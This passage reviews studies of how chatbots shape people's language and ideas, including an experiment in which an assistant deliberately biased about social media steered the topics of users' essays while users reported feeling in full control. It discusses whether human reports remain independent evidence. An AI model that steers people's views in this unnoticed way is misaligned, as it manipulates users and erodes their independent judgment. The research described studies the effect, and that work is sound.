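They tested the cause directly in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed the pattern. Random assignment makes this convincing evidence that a chatbot can change people's word choices. But the participants were all native English speakers, and the experiment was one short session,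 so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Evidence about ideas is more relevant to a posterior. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with an assistant deliberately biased for or against it. Topics in the assistant's suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the team accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. In interviews, writers said they had felt in full control. Some of the overlap in topics may reflect the writers' influence on the assistant, which based its suggestions on what they had already typed.

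How people use a model also seems to matter. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which essays by heavy users of AI were unusually alike, while essays by people who only consulted it stayed closer to those written without it. If participants chose how heavily to use the model, differences between the people may explain part of this result.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor for models trained on it. This is a fair warning about style, but a patient who has picked up the word "delve" from a chatbot can still give independent evidence about a headache. A report of a side effect is not independent if the patient makes it because a chatbot said to expect one. None of these studies measured how often people pass on a model's factual claims as their own. Researchers could measure this by having a chatbot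 mention randomly chosen obscure claims, then checking weeks later which of them participants include in their own writing.
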